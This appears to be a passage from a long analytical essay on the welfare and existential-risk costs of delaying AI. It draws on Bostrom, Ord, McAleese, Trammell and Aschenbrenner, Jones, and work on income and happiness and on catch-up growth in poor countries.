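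The same delay can therefore lose 10^21 lives and still reduce the total by only one part in 10 billion, the equivalent of a quarter of a second in an 80-year life. The assumed number of lives per star greatly changes the absolute loss but not the share lost, because it multiplies the loss and the total equally. The same would be true of a larger estimate that Bostrom mentions, 10^46 lives per century, though he finds its assumptions too generous.

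The 10^21 lives lost to a year's delay would outweigh almost anything that happens on Earth this century. But anyone who counts those lives must also count the other 10^31, and as with any long plateau, a change that affects all of them can easily matter more than one lost year. Bostrom therefore concludes that making settlement more likely is far more important than making it happen sooner.

Some of the lost lives might also only be postponed. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7%. If future engineers could use mass this way, the starlight wasted in a year would be a trivial part of their supply. Simulated minds might even benefit from waiting, because erasing information takes less energy in a colder universe, although other researchers have questioned how much this would help. If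 people can save the energy and use it later, Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is much less convincing as a measure of permanent loss.

### Whether anyone loses those lives

A more basic objection is that people who never exist don't lose anything. On a *person-affecting* view of ethics, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. A delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it may not make any particular person in the far future worse off. On this view, Bostrom's 10^21 lives don't count as a loss.

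Bostrom replies that even this view gives some weight to settling space, because people alive today might live long enough to benefit. He thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%. Speed then matters more than on his main view, since people are dying while they wait. But this loss falls on people alive now, and it is far smaller than the one that made his argument famous.

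His estimate also requires giving distant lives nearly the same weight as present ones. He says that some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, but a constant yearly rate would have to be extremely low. Settlers would need at least 50 million years to reach the centre of the supercluster. At a discount rate of 0.0001% a year, 10^21 lives that far in the future would count for less than one life today.

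### Whether anyone could go

Large-scale settlement may also be impossible. Spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies, slow down on arrival and build a new settlement from materials they found there. Ord thinks this would take very impressive engineering and would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. About 98% of the matter in reach is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas that may be too thin to collect.

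Doubts about feasibility reduce the expected loss, but it remains large in absolute terms. If the chance of settling the supercluster were one in a million, a year's delay would still lose 10^15 biological lives on average. The expected total would fall by the same factor as the expected loss, so the share lost to delay would not change.

The share lost to delay could be larger if other civilisations are also expanding. Suppose rivals a billion light years away in every direction set out when we would have without the delay, and everyone travels at nearly the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a year's delay moves the boundary where we meet them half a light year closer to the Earth. We would lose about one part in 330 million of our region, more than ten times Ord's figure, although the rivals would use those stars.

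A civilisation that never travels far from home loses much less by waiting. Escaping the Milky Way from Earth's position requires travelling at about 0.2% of the speed of light. If no settlers ever reach that speed, they may never leave the galaxy, in which case the expansion of the universe removes no resources they could have used.

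## How the date of humanity's end changes the cost of delay

The estimate that a year's delay loses about a year at the ceiling assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord shows that whether bringing progress forward makes the future better or worse can depend on this assumption. The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a delay.

### A fixed end and an end that progress brings

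Suppose the value of human life this year is 1 unit. The value of a year rises steadily to 10 over the next century, then stays there for 900 years until humanity ends. The whole future is worth 9,550 units.

Now suppose all progress stops for the first year. The delayed world has an extra year worth 1 and then follows the original history. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, the delayed world misses the last year of that history, which was worth 10, so the delay loses 9 units overall. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that kills everyone soon after its invention, then the invention and the end both come a year later. The delayed world gets every year of the original history plus the extra one, so the delay gains 1 unit.

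If $v_0$ is the value of a year now, $v_\tau$ is the value of the final year and *D* is the length of the delay, the change in total value is

$$-D\,(v_\tau-v_0)\ \text{ if the end is fixed},\qquad +D\,v_0\ \text{ if the end moves with progress}.$$

As with output below a ceiling, the path between the start and the end doesn't affect the cost of a delay. Ord compares advancing progress, when this also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. A delay that also postpones the end is like playing an early track twice.

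Ord's examples of fixed ends include asteroids, supervolcanoes and the Sun burning out. Progress might instead bring the end through nuclear war, exhausted resources or a build-up of bureaucracy. He doesn't try to judge which kind is more likely. He adds that the argument also applies to outcomes other than extinction. If a totalitarian regime would leave life permanently worse than it is today, the cost of delay depends on whether the delay also postpones the regime.

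These examples assume a delay to all progress, and some of them belong in a different category if only AI is delayed. Nuclear weapons already exist, so a pause in AI would probably leave the date of a nuclear war fixed. A catastrophe caused by AI is the clearest case of an end that a pause would postpone. An engineered pandemic is in between, since biologists could continue their work without better AI, though probably more slowly.

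Nobody knows whether the date of humanity's end is fixed, but a delay can lose much more if it is than it gains if it isn't. Ord calculates that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress breaks even at a 10% chance of a fixed end. In the example, a 10% chance of losing 9 units from a delay exactly offsets a 90% chance of gaining 1. In general, the break-even chance is the value of a present year divided by that of a final year, $v_0/v_\tau$, so it falls to 1% if final years are a hundred times as good.

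Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, and it works equally well as a case against delay. However, a delay removes final years only from futures with a fixed end, so only those final years count. A civilisation that survives until the stars burn out might enjoy years far more than ten times as good as ours. If an asteroid struck when life was only twice as good as it is now, the break-even chance would be 50%.

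### Four ways to change the future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord describes four simple changes to the future, each with an opposite. The table applies the opposites to the same 1,000-year example.

| Change | Its opposite | Example of the opposite | Effect if the end is fixed | Effect if progress brings the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement: everything happens earlier | Delay | Progress stops for one year | −9 | +1 |
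| Speed-up: all of history runs faster | Slow-down | Every stage takes 1% longer | −4.5 | +95.5 |
| Gain: every year improves by a fixed amount | Loss | Every year is worth 0.1 less | −100 | −100 |
| Enhancement: every year improves by a fixed percentage | Diminution | Every year is worth 1% less | −95.5 | −95.5 |

Delaying AI by a year is the reverse of an advancement. A permanent speed limit on AI would be closer to a slow-down. If progress brings about humanity's end, a slow-down gains more than a delay because it adds ten years in the example instead of one.

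A delay could also cause the other two changes as side effects. If a species that AI would have saved dies out during the wait, that is a loss. If the wait locks in worse values, that is a diminution, while locking in better values would be an enhancement. Benefits of AI that only arrive late are neither losses nor diminutions.

Reducing the near-term risk of *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, works much like an enhancement. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125, however long that future is.

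### Risk that builds up and risk that comes once

A single known end date is a simplification, since humanity faces some risk every year. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk to the timing of AI. *State risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. *Transition risk* comes from crossing a threshold, such as building the first AI much more capable than people.

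Suppose every year at roughly today's level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and that better technology will remove the danger in 50 years. The total risk is 4.9%. Freezing progress for a year extends the dangerous period to 51 years and raises the total to 5.0%. If instead the only danger is a one-time 5% risk when people build advanced AI, the same freeze leaves the total at 5%.

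With transition risk alone, the delay therefore gains a year at today's standard of living, as in Ord's case where progress brings about humanity's end. Even a little state risk can turn this gain into a loss. In the 9,550-unit example, the extra year adds 1 unit, but an additional 0.1% risk of losing everything afterwards lowers the expected total by about 9.5 units. The delay is a net gain only if the yearly state risk is below about 1 in 9,550. This assumes that nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

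### How faster growth could lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this reasoning into a growth model. In its simplest form, the yearly risk *h* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Growing technology passes through each level once, so adding up the yearly risks gives

$$R=\int \frac{h(A)}{\text{speed of progress at }A}\,dA,$$

and the chance of surviving forever is $e^{-R}$. If a dangerous range of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year and takes 20 years to pass through, it adds 2% to *R*. At twice the speed, it adds only 1%.

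Faster progress helps only if later technology is much safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, whatever the speed of progress. Stopping forever also makes a catastrophe certain, because the yearly risk then stays above zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a disaster returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again.

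This simple model doesn't explain why technology would ever become safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can sacrifice some consumption to reduce risk. Technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but it also makes people richer. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At first the government sacrifices nothing and risk rises with technology. Later it sacrifices a growing share of consumption and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

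In the simulation, technology grows at 2% a year, and the risk of humanity ending is 0.1% a year today. That risk peaks at about 0.16% a year about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping technology ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten risky years. By the same arithmetic, freezing technology for one year would lower it by about 0.07 percentage points.

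Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values to make the illustration clear, so they aren't forecasts. With these values, risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year after its peak, a rate that halves it in about 170 years. More than nine tenths of the total risk comes after the peak.

A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and growth would take it through a high peak. With the simulation's numbers, humanity could stay at today's risk of 0.1% a year for about 430 years before the total risk matched the 35% from going ahead with growth. Stagnation would therefore be safer for the next few centuries, but would eventually lead to extinction if it continued. Waiting 430 years and then going ahead would be worse than going ahead now, because humanity would face both risks.

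### What the result depends on

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity can survive in the long run only if people's desire for more consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer. Economists measure how quickly it fades with the *curvature of utility*, γ (gamma), which has to be above 1 for survival to be possible. Below 1, the government keeps accepting too much risk for extra consumption, and faster growth can even bring the expected date of catastrophe forward.

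Safety must also be affordable, meaning that a society could reduce risk by keeping its consumption constant and spending all its new wealth on safety. In the original 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth raises risk strongly and returns to research diminish rapidly.

According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this earlier model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think answers his objection.

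The assumption that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly is harder to defend. The result doesn't require them to care much about the distant future, since it holds for any discount rate as long as γ is above 1. But it does require them to act on the dangers they face, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work in which Shulman and Thornley argue that current policy is far from optimal. Competing countries may also leave safety to one another, which a model with a single decision-maker can't represent.

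If policy doesn't respond, protective measures have to advance along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly risk is technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls in proportion to the inverse square of time however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

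This counterexample is closer to the AI slowdowns that people propose, in which safety research continues while more capable models are delayed. The result about faster growth applies to progress as a whole, so it is weak evidence against such a slowdown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### When development itself is dangerous

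A reader of *Existential risk and economic growth* argued that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, risk would fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That seems too optimistic, since nuclear weapons would still exist, but it is reasonable to think that inventing and deploying new technologies causes much of the danger.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time spent facing it, so the total risk doesn't change. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, perhaps in the latter case because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

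A world with both kinds of risk can move too fast or too slowly. Suppose existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, AI development at today's pace adds 1% a year, and ζ is 2. The table shows the risk of making the amount of progress that now takes a year.

| Pace of progress | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.05% | 2% | 2.05% |
| Today's | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
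| Half | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| A third | 0.3% | 0.33% | 0.63% |
| A tenth | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

These illustrative numbers show why a pause and a slowdown can affect risk differently even if both delay AI by a year. Halving the pace for two years produces one year's worth of progress at a total risk of 0.7%. Stopping for a year and then making the same progress at full speed carries a total risk of 1.2%, because the pause adds a year of existing dangers and leaves the development risk unchanged. If chips pile up during the pause and progress restarts faster than before, the development risk rises. On these numbers, a pause is worthwhile only if it makes the later transition safer, while a slowdown can reduce risk simply by lowering the pace.

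A passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) makes a similar point. If risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in their latest abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

Good policy makes a high rate more plausible. If the government is already sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk with the values in the 2024 simulation, unless ζ is above 5. But this depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates this advantage.

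### Other dangers during the wait

Delaying AI also delays any protection it would provide against other dangers. McAleese assumes that a superintelligent AI that does what people intend could eliminate all further existential risks. If it eliminated only half of them, delaying it would add half as much risk.

Natural dangers add almost nothing to the yearly risk. McAleese uses Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all of them together, or 0.0001% a year. People create larger risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Spread evenly, these three come to about 0.035% a year. The true yearly figure may be lower now and higher later, because much of the pandemic risk depends on biotechnology that doesn't exist yet.

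McAleese guesses that AI would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay removes nearly thirty times as much risk as it adds. But he calls both estimates very uncertain. If a year of research lowered AI risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the delay would add more risk than it removed.

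Some of the most alarming claims about life without AI are about stopping AI permanently. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman as saying that the alternative to making AI go well is waiting for an asteroid. At the risk McAleese cites, about one in a million per century, that wait would average 100 million years. Scott Alexander puts the chance that a world without AI will "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50%, but this combines extinction with economic decline. Nora Belrose worries that the world government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. This objection is more serious because the ban could itself cause the kind of ending it was meant to prevent, but a short delay needs much less enforcement.

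### Whether discounting hides the problem

Ord thinks economists have overlooked the end date partly because their models often assume that progress continues forever. In such a model, there is always more progress to make, so bringing progress forward never uses it up. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year takes benefits from the next and the debt never comes due.

Discounting can make the end date almost irrelevant, even in a model that has one. In the 1,000-year example, a one-year freeze loses 9 units if the end is fixed and gains 1 if progress brings the end. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the freeze loses about 5.7 units in both cases. By the year 1,000, a unit of value counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of what it counts for today, so whether humanity gets that last year makes almost no difference. If progress brings the end, the delayed world still gets everything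 it would have had without the freeze, only later, so the loss comes entirely from counting later years for less.

Ord accepts discounting money, since a dollar matters less to richer people, but he objects to giving people's welfare less weight because they live later. If advancing progress is good only because later welfare counts for less, he says, the argument is about "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit.

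Tjalling Koopmans and other economists have argued that without discounting, an endless future has infinite total value, which makes policies hard to compare. Ord avoids this by giving every future an end date and asking how the comparison changes as that date moves later. He also points out that discounting doesn't guarantee a finite total, because value could grow faster than the discount rate.

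Another reply is that a discount rate can represent the chance that humanity won't exist. A comment on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* makes this case for a rate slightly above zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow their discount rate to include natural extinction risk. This is a good reason to give distant years less weight, but using a constant rate assumes that a delay can't change the danger. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI, since a delay could change both the date and the size of the risk.

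Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem for human-made risks by calculating the chance of survival directly. The government in their model may discount the future heavily when it chooses a policy, but in calculating that chance they give a catastrophe in a thousand years the same weight as one tomorrow. Their case for faster growth doesn't depend on impatience, so Ord's objection to discounting doesn't defeat it.

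## From lost output to lost welfare

An extra $1,000 means much more to someone who lives on $5,000 a year than to someone who lives on $500,000. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, where utility means the welfare people get from what they consume. A loss of output that would be serious for poor people can therefore be trivial once they are much richer.

The standard formula for the utility of a year of life is

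$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\log c\ \text{ when }\gamma=1.$$

Here *c* is consumption, measured as a multiple of today's American average, and γ is the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. The constant ū sets the value of being alive relative to death, which has zero utility.

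In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) chooses ū to match what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and their average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. In the formula, this makes today's utility 6, so ū is 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 if γ is 2, and 6.5 if γ is 3.

When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on a person's utility. If γ is 2, a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, only a sixth more than a year of average American life today.

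### A year's wait for abundance

Suppose AI would give everyone unlimited consumption as soon as it arrived, but it arrives a year late. If γ is 2, an average American spends that year at a utility of 6 instead of 7. The loss of 1 is a sixth of the value of a year of life at today's consumption, or about two months of life. If γ is 3, the loss is about one month.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the loss depends on how rich people would have become. A 50-fold rise in consumption adds 3.9 to utility, and missing a year of it is equivalent to losing about eight months.

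| Consumption with AI, compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 1.3 | γ = 1.6 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 1.4 months | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 4.6 months | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 times | 7.8 months | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These figures also hold if abundance arrives gradually, because the total utility lost by shifting a whole path, like the total output lost, doesn't depend on the shape of the rise. If consumption takes decades to rise, someone who lives to see it reach its final level still loses about two months when γ is 2, but the loss is spread in small amounts over those decades.

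The value of a year of life is also uncertain. The American government range that Clancy used puts it at about 7 to 37 times average consumption. People who value life more would give up less of it to become rich sooner. With γ at 2, a person at the low end of the range would give up 52 days of life to avoid waiting a year for unlimited consumption, and a person at the high end would give up 10 days.

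### When a permanent gap stops mattering

In the example where growth rises from 2% to 10%, starting the faster growth a year late leaves output 7.7% lower at every later date. Assuming consumption rises in line with output, the next table shows how much welfare an average person loses each year from that gap, measured in time lived at today's standard of living.

| Years since the boom was due | Consumption without the delay | Yearly cost if γ = 1 | Yearly cost if γ = 2 | Yearly cost if γ = 3 |
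|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times today's | 4.9 days | 4.6 days | 4.3 days |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 4.9 days | 1.9 days | 17 hours |
| 30 | 20 times | 4.9 days | 6 hours | 19 minutes |
| 50 | 148 times | 4.9 days | 49 minutes | 21 seconds |

With γ at 2, all the yearly losses together come to only about seven weeks, even if the gap lasts forever.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a 7.7% output gap takes away the same 4.9 days' worth of welfare every year, however rich people become. The losses total about eight months over the first fifty years and keep growing. A permanent loss of output can therefore be a permanent loss of welfare if γ is 1, but if γ is 2 or more, the yearly welfare loss shrinks to almost nothing as people get richer. In that case, whether later researchers make up for a pause would matter much less for welfare than for output during a long boom.

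### How quickly extra income loses its value

Estimates of γ from American and British data average about 1.6, with a margin of error from roughly 1.2 to 2. Most come from how people spread their spending over time. If people save much more when interest rates rise, they can't mind uneven consumption very much, which suggests a low γ.

Happiness surveys give lower values of γ. *The Marginal Utility of Income* used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and all six gave estimates between 1.19 and 1.34. At those values, the welfare loss from waiting a year for a 50-fold rise in consumption is between four and six months. The agreement is impressive, but the estimates depend on treating survey answers as a direct measure of utility, so that moving from 4 to 5 on the scale is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8.

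Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises needs strong assumptions like this one. He says there is no objective way to compare one person's welfare with another's, so anyone who relies on such an estimate must use judgment.

We can check Jones's formula against how much more people pay for safety as they get richer, and it fits badly. With γ at 2, someone who is 1% richer should pay about 2.2% more to avoid the same small risk of death. With logarithmic utility, they should pay about 1.2% more. The observed figure averages about 0.6%. Taken literally, that would put γ below one half, which is hard to believe because it would mean that people care little about large swings in income. The formula probably describes attitudes to death poorly, yet Jones uses those attitudes to set today's utility at 6.

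All this evidence also comes from incomes that people already have. Nobody knows whether the same γ applies at 50 times today's consumption.

### Whether richer people stop getting happier

If satisfaction levelled off at an ordinary American income, most Americans would lose almost no welfare by waiting for abundance. In a 2010 study, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that people's day-to-day feelings stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, although their overall ratings of their lives kept rising.

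Later evidence mostly contradicts the plateau. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), by the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth, uses 1.7 million reports from 33,391 working Americans about how they felt during the day. Both how good they felt and how satisfied they were with life rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and concluded, in *Income and emotional well-being*, that the plateau exists only among the least happy 20% of people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even that. The reanalysis took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it, and its method allowed happiness to jump suddenly at that point. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no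 strong evidence of flattening. If the curve does flatten, it may do so only above $200,000, where there are few people to measure.

Killingsworth later studied much richer people. *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people. Low earners' average satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy groups' was close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. The gap in satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

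Logarithmic utility predicts a straight line against log income, so these results seem to favour a γ of 1. But they don't show that money caused the difference, since satisfied people may also earn more. And a scale that stops at 7 can't show whether utility has an upper limit. If the wealthy already score close to 6, their scores can rise by only about one point, however much AI adds to their wealth.

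*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, however, describes analyses of American and German surveys in which income had no relationship with daily happiness.

It is also hard to predict the effect of making everyone richer by comparing rich and poor people today, because part of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than the neighbours. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* reports that Americans became about three times richer over 65 years but no happier. If happiness rose with the logarithm of income, tripling everyone's income should have added as much happiness as the gap between someone earning $50,000 and someone earning $150,000.

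*Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) found a more mixed pattern among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Both absolute and relative income reduced negative emotions, but only relative income increased positive ones. An AI boom that made everyone richer might therefore relieve a lot of distress without making comfortable people much happier.

People may also change what they mean by a high score, so someone who rates her life at 5 out of 7 today could have a much better life than someone who gave the same answer in 1960. The surveys are good evidence against a plateau at $75,000, but much weaker evidence that a 50-fold rise in everyone's income would be worth anything like eight months for each year of it.

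### Goods that nobody could buy before

The formula treats consumption as a single quantity that is larger in a richer future. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses raise welfare, but only up to a limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of that society could be with any number of horses. New goods must therefore have raised the limit.

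Economists sometimes try to value a new product by asking how much extra income would make up for not having it. Trammell points out that no amount would be enough if the product offers something the old goods can't provide at any price. Smartphones would raise the limit on how well off income could make people in a world of horses, but a loaf of bread twice as big would not, because people could already buy two loaves.

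In his model, people spread their spending evenly over the range of distinct goods, and the highest possible utility rises in proportion to that range. With γ at 2, Jones's formula is the special case where the range never changes. If *n* is the range of goods compared with today's, utility becomes

$$u=7n-\frac{n^2}{c}.$$

If AI brought unlimited consumption and 10% more distinct goods, the maximum would rise from 7 to 7.7, and the loss from a year's wait would be 3.4 months of present life instead of two. If AI doubled the range of goods, the maximum would be 14 and the loss would be 16 months. The loss would be longer than the wait because a year of the new life would be worth more than two years of the present one.

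New goods can also make the welfare loss from a permanent consumption gap persist. If the range of goods grew as fast as consumption, welfare would grow at the same rate and never level off. A world 7.7% behind in both would then have 7.7% less welfare every year, even with γ at 2.

Trammell finds some support for his model in the fact that people avoid financial risk as if γ were high but save for a richer future as if it were low. New goods could explain both. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%, and people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience. The usual formula then gives a γ of 1. If the range of goods also grows by 1% a year, the true γ is 2, and people save because their extra money will buy things that don't exist yet. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he concludes that standard models typically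 understate the welfare benefits of growth.

But other explanations fit the same behaviour. People might save because they expect to develop expensive habits or to compete with neighbours who are also getting richer. Trammell mentions both possibilities and doesn't claim that new goods fully explain the saving. If habits or competition explain it, growth improves people's lives less than their saving suggests.

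America's flat happiness scores also pose a problem for Trammell's argument, because the past 65 years brought many new goods. His argument still works well for things like a cure for dementia, which no amount of present-day consumption can replace. For other products, it is hard to predict which would raise the limit.

### People who are still poor

The two-month figure is for someone with average American consumption. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $400,000 a year loses the equivalent of only six days of average American life by waiting a year for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes $20,000 loses four months, and someone who consumes $10,000 loses eight.

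An estimate for a person with average consumption can therefore badly understate the average loss. If half of a population consumed $10,000 each and the other half $70,000 each, average consumption would still be $40,000, but the average loss from the wait would be about four and a half months instead of two.

The formula fails for people who are poorer still. With γ at 2, living on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of American consumption, has negative utility, which would make it worse than death. Billions of people have incomes around that level and plainly want to go on living. Accounting for lower prices in poor countries reduces the problem a little, but a γ of 2 still can't describe everyone from subsistence farmers to billionaires. Logarithmic utility avoids the problem at any realistic income.

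Poor people would also lose this much only if abundance reached them as soon as it reached everyone else. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that it would reach them later. AI will probably automate office work before physical work such as farming and mining, which poor countries rely on more. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, which makes robots more expensive to finance. Many places also lack the reliable electricity and experienced managers that automated factories need.

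Low wages make the problem worse. In the post's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so using the robot would cost an extra $48,000 a year.

The accompanying technical note, Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns these obstacles into a single lag:

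$$\text{lag}=\text{years for machine costs to halve}\times\log_2(\text{cost disadvantage}).$$

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country lags by about ten years. Lags for past technologies were similar. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight. But once a technology arrives, countries outside the West have typically used it about half as intensively as Western countries, so Latham-Proença adds a few years to the lag.

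His central scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is about $4,200. Growth in rich countries climbs from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and poor countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is roughly $22,000, compared with about $108,000 without the lag.

To value this, he uses logarithmic utility and assigns $500 to a 1% rise in one person's income for a year and $100,000 to a year of healthy life. Shortening the lag by one year is then worth as much as saving 115 million lives.

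That figure measures the value of faster adoption in poor countries, not the loss from delaying AI everywhere, but we can use it and the model to estimate that loss. If AI started a year late and the ten-year lag stayed the same, poor countries would get their boost in year 11 instead of year 10. Within the 25-year window, the loss would be equivalent to roughly 100 million lives, or about seven months of healthy life for each of the 5.4 billion people.

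Latham-Proença calls his central number "too fragile for a literal bet". These figures depend heavily on how much income is assumed to improve welfare. A unit of logarithmic utility is worth half a year of healthy life in Coefficient Giving's method, but only a sixth of a year of American life in Jones's. With Jones's figure, the loss from the same delay would be equivalent to about 33 million lives. The scenario also assumes that machines will do every task within 15 years. If they do only half of the work that people do now, the loss from the ten-year lag is 63% smaller, and if full automation takes 30 years, it is 60% smaller.

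The lag may also oversimplify what happens to poor countries. Britain was about five times richer than Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times richer now. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. He added that AI could take over the low-wage factory work through which a few poor countries became rich. If he is right, people in the poorest countries would lose less from a delay, but only because they had less to gain from AI.

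Some benefits could reach poor countries sooner. They might import new medicines and cheaper goods long before they automated their own economies, and AI could give a chemical plant in Nigeria some of the expertise it now lacks. Coefficient Giving doubts that this would remove the lag, which seems right for physical production. But a country can use a cheap vaccine without having a robot workforce, so the ten-year figure is probably too pessimistic for medicine.

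Governments could make up for a delay by shortening the lag or by giving people money directly. According to the lag formula, reducing the cost disadvantage by about a fifth, for example through cheaper loans or more reliable electricity, would shorten the lag by a year. Raising the incomes of all 5.4 billion people by 10% through direct transfers would cost about $2.3 trillion a year at first, or 2% of world output, which is much more than rich countries give now. By Coefficient Giving's method, these transfers would take about 13 years to make up for a one-year delay. Anyone who opposes a delay for the sake of the poor should probably care at least as much about getting AI's benefits to them once it arrives.

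### Longer lives and more people

An extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, unlike an extra car. With γ at 2, another year of life in abundance is worth 7, the maximum, even to someone who already has everything money can buy.

Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. This would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, because his model has no ageing and the risk of death is the same at every age. If this improvement came a year late, each person would face an extra 0.5% risk of losing 200 years of life, which is an expected loss of one year. At a utility of 7, that year is worth 14 months of life at today's standard of living, compared with two months for the delay in consumption.

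Discounting at 1% a year reduces this loss from 14 months to about five, because most of the lost years are far in the future. That is still more than twice the loss from consumption, which explains why better medicine makes such a difference to the risks Jones would accept.

About 60 million people die each year, so halving the death rate a year late would mean around 30 million more deaths. But no AI could halve the death rate on the day of its release, because new treatments need trials and factories, and hospitals have to start using them. A delay also affects medicine less if it applies only to the most capable general models, since researchers could go on designing drugs with existing ones. A slowdown's effect on health depends on how long it postpones medical progress, which for a one-year slowdown could be anywhere from almost no time to the full year.

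The value of adding people doesn't level off in the same way either, at least for those who judge the future by everyone's total welfare. With γ at 2, one person with 50 times today's consumption has a utility of 6.98. If ten people share the same goods, each has five times today's consumption and a utility of 6.8, for a total of 68. On this view, if an economy can support more people, using its extra output to do so is much more valuable than making the existing population richer.

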